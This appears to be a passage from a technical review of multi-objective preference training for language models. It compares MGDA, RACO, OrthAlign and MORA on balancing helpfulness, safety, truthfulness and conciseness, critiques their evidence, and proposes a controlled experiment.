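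But using one set of gradients to choose the weights and another to take the step loses MGDA's guarantee. If the second loss in the example is twice the first, the new weights are 0.31 and 0.69. The step becomes (−0.03, 0.69), which slightly lowers the first score.

The main language-model test used Gemma-2-2b-it and four objectives from UltraFeedback: instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. MGDA-Decoupled improved the overall net win rate (wins minus losses) by 2.3 percentage points over the starting model, and no other method had a statistically significant gain. It beat equal weights by only 0.3 to 0.7 points on each objective. Vári-Kakas and colleagues point out that some of these objectives overlap, and that conflicting objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, might benefit more from the method. They did not train for harmlessness, so this is untested.

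MGDA also ignores the user's priorities. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from the user's weighted sum of gradients and corrects it. Its method, RACO, searches within a fixed distance of that sum for the step that most helps the objective gaining least.

Suppose the user gives the first objective a weight of 0.2 and the second 0.8. The weighted sum is (−0.2, 0.8), which lowers the first score by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.9. If the permitted distance is 40% of the sum's length, the correction moves the step to (0.13, 0.8), which raises the first score by 0.13 and the second by 0.74.

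RACO also clips the correction so that each objective's coefficient in it is no larger than the user's weight for that objective. Chen and colleagues say this prevents an objective from gaining more than its assigned importance. But RACO then rescales the correction to a fixed length, which can undo the clipping. In the example, the correction comes entirely from the first objective, and that objective's share of the step rises from 20% to 40% with or without clipping. Clipping does have an effect when the correction mixes several objectives, and it improved the results in the paper's ablation, especially at lopsided weights.

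In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to write summaries that were good and short. RACO reached a better Pareto front than two other methods that train without a reward model. It often improved quality and conciseness together when the others improved one and worsened the other.

RACO's convergence theorem suggests why this gain has limits. Any point RACO converges to is a stationary point of the ordinary weighted loss, so RACO improves how training reaches the same kind of solution as weighted training. In practice it may reach a different solution, because a language model's loss has many stationary points and training stops early.

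The data also limit how well a model can satisfy both objectives. In 60% of the training pairs, the better summary was the longer one, so the quality and conciseness labels were opposites. On these pairs, the gradients of the two losses point in opposite directions for any network, and no parameter setting can satisfy both labels.

The front plots a score for each objective, the average of σ(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)), where y_w is the summary preferred on that objective and y_l is the other one. When the two objectives have opposite labels for a pair, their values for that pair always add up to 1. If both averages rise, the combined gain must therefore come from pairs where the same summary is preferred on both objectives. RACO raised the scores on those pairs but did not resolve the disagreement in the rest.

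### Prompts that invite only one quality

Huang and colleagues apply a similar argument to prompts. Their project leader, Liang Lin, is also the first author of the OrthAlign paper, which attributed the conflict to training updates. They now argue that much of the conflict arises because a typical safety prompt is only a request for something harmful and a typical helpfulness prompt carries no risk. Each prompt then limits how well any answer can score on both safety and helpfulness.

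To test this, they had a model write 16, 32 and 64 answers to each prompt. A language-model judge rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, and the classifier Llama Guard marked each answer as safe or unsafe. On ordinary prompts, the share of answers rated 4 or 5 changed by less than two percentage points as the number of samples grew. On harmful prompts, over 30% of answers got the lowest helpfulness rating, and sampling more answers did not improve the distribution.

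These stable distributions are weak evidence of a ceiling, because the share of answers with a given rating should stay about the same however many answers the model writes. Only the best answer should improve. If 5% of answers to a harmful prompt were both safe and highly rated, the chance of finding at least one would rise from 56% with 16 samples to 96% with 64. The right measure of a ceiling is the rating of the best safe answer to each prompt.

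For each prompt, Huang and colleagues trained the model to prefer the safe answer with the highest reward to a bad one. When they trained for safety and helpfulness together, the helpfulness win rate was 54.4% with 16 samples per prompt, 53.0% with 32 and 54.3% with 64, so drawing more samples did not help. But every sample came from the same model, so the limit may lie in what that model can write rather than in the prompts. If people wrote safe answers to the same prompts and the judge rated them well above the model's best attempts, that would show that the model was the limit.

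The definition of helpfulness further limits how well a model can score on both objectives. The judge is instructed to ignore whether an answer is illegal or dangerous and to reward it for fulfilling the request. A refusal will therefore almost certainly score badly, and even an offer of legal alternatives may only partly fulfil the request. On these prompts, there is a real trade-off between helpfulness and safety that neither OrthAlign nor RACO could remove.

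That trade-off cannot explain all the damage. Training for safety alone reduced the helpfulness win rate from 50% to 35.9% on a benchmark of general requests, most of which involve no trade-off. The loss is therefore probably interference, as with the yogurt refusals. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to fall back on stock refusals.

### Combining requests in one prompt

Their method, MORA, changes the training prompts so that a good answer has to show both qualities:

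1. Find safety prompts whose answers have an average helpfulness rating below 3.5.
2. Pair each one with a random harmless request, and have a language model combine them into a natural-sounding message. Make four versions.
3. Have the model being trained write eight answers to each version.
4. Discard versions whose answers are all safe or all unsafe.
5. Keep the version with the widest gap in reward between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe one, and use those two answers as a DPO training pair.

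In a combined message, a user might ask for a household budget and, in passing, for a way to inflate an insurance claim. The best answer would provide the budget and decline to help with the fraud. A blanket refusal would be safe but would probably get a lower reward, so training would encourage the model to refuse only the fraudulent part.

Huang and colleagues replaced the ordinary safety data with 5,856 of these pairs and repeated OrthAlign's four experiments. On average, MORA scored 11.0 points higher than OrthAlign on harmlessness, 7.6 on helpfulness and 3.5 on truthfulness. With Llama-3-SFT and UltraFeedback, for example, MORA scored 99.7 on harmlessness, 76.6 on helpfulness and 72.5 on truthfulness. When they trained for harmlessness and helpfulness together, MORA scored 96.5% and 79.1%, compared with 95.0% and 69.1% for MO-ODPO, the earlier method that writes preference weights into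 the prompt.

The gains are large, but combined prompts may not be the only cause. The scores for OrthAlign and the other baselines match those in the OrthAlign paper to two decimal places, so they were probably copied from there rather than measured again. MORA also trained on fresh answers from the current model, chosen by a 27-billion-parameter reward model. Better training pairs could explain the higher truthfulness, which the combined prompts were not designed to improve.

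In an ablation, Huang and colleagues trained a model for helpfulness, then for safety with up to 5,000 MORA pairs added to the usual data. Helpfulness rose with the number of pairs, reaching about 73%, while harmlessness stayed above 97%. Each MORA prompt contains an ordinary request, so the extra pairs may simply have helped the model retain its helpfulness during safety training. Adding the same requests as separate prompts would test this.

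The benchmarks used to evaluate MORA test harmlessness on plainly harmful requests and helpfulness on general ones. A model can do well on both by learning when to refuse, even if none of its answers becomes both safer and more helpful. MORA's results are therefore better evidence that the choice of training prompts affects interference between objectives than that it removes the trade-off between them on a single prompt.

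### Varying the prompts and the updates separately

To separate the two explanations, researchers could train four versions of the same model:

| | Ordinary updates | Orthogonal updates |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests in separate prompts | A | B |
| The same requests combined in single prompts | C | D |

All four would need the same requests, the same amount of training text, and the same method of sampling and selecting answers. The experimenters would train in both orders, harmlessness first and helpfulness first, and repeat B and D with random directions instead of the ones OrthAlign chooses. They would test every model on ordinary, harmful and combined requests, and measure the angle between the two objectives' gradients throughout training.

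If the updates are the main cause, B should keep much more of the first objective than A, and D should improve on C by a similar amount. The gradients in C should still conflict strongly. If the prompts are the main cause, C should recover most of what A loses, its gradients should conflict less, and D should add little to C. If B does no better with OrthAlign's directions than with random ones, its benefit comes from restricting the update rather than separating the objectives.
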